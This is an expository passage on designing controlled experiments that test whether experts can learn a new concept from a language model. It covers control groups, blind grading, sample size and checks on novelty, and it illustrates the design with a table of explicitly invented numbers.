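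For many concepts in language models, teaching the concept to experts may be the best available test. The AlphaZero study tried this with four grandmasters but had no control group. A stronger experiment would randomly assign experts to two groups. One group would study examples of the candidate concept, while the other spent the same time studying the same model's solutions to unrelated problems. If the model teaches by conversation, both groups should spend equal time talking to it.

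With invented numbers, the results might look like this.

| Group | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| Studied the candidate concept | 25% | 50% |
| Studied unrelated solutions | 25% | 35% |

Practice and general exposure to the model would explain about 10 points of the first group's gain, and the concept's examples would explain the other 15. Half of each group should take test A first and the other half test B first, so that the gain can't come from one test being easier. Graders shouldn't know who was in which group.

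The experiment would also need more people. Each group would have to give about 170 answers to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between 50 and 35 per cent at the usual 5 per cent significance level. If each expert answered 12 problems, that would take at least 14 experts per group, and more in practice because one person's answers tend to be alike. A chess experiment would therefore need at least 28 grandmasters. It would be easier to recruit that many mathematicians or doctors.

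Where possible, researchers should mark the experts' answers against an independent standard, such as a verified proof or a later diagnosis, because experts who agree with the model may have learned its mistakes. They could also ask the experts to teach the concept to colleagues who had never seen the model's examples. If the colleagues also improved, people would no longer depend on the model for the concept.

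None of this would show that the concept was new. Before the lessons, researchers should ask the experts to sort some examples and explain their choices. An expert who already sorts them as the model does probably has the concept. Researchers should also search the literature for the idea and for its separate parts.

Searching for the concept in earlier work would be more useful after experts have learned it, because it is hard to look for an idea that nobody in the team can yet express. Those experts can search for it in different words and show their explanation to specialists in neighbouring fields. Group theorists did something like this when they traced the key step of one of OpenAI's proofs to earlier papers.
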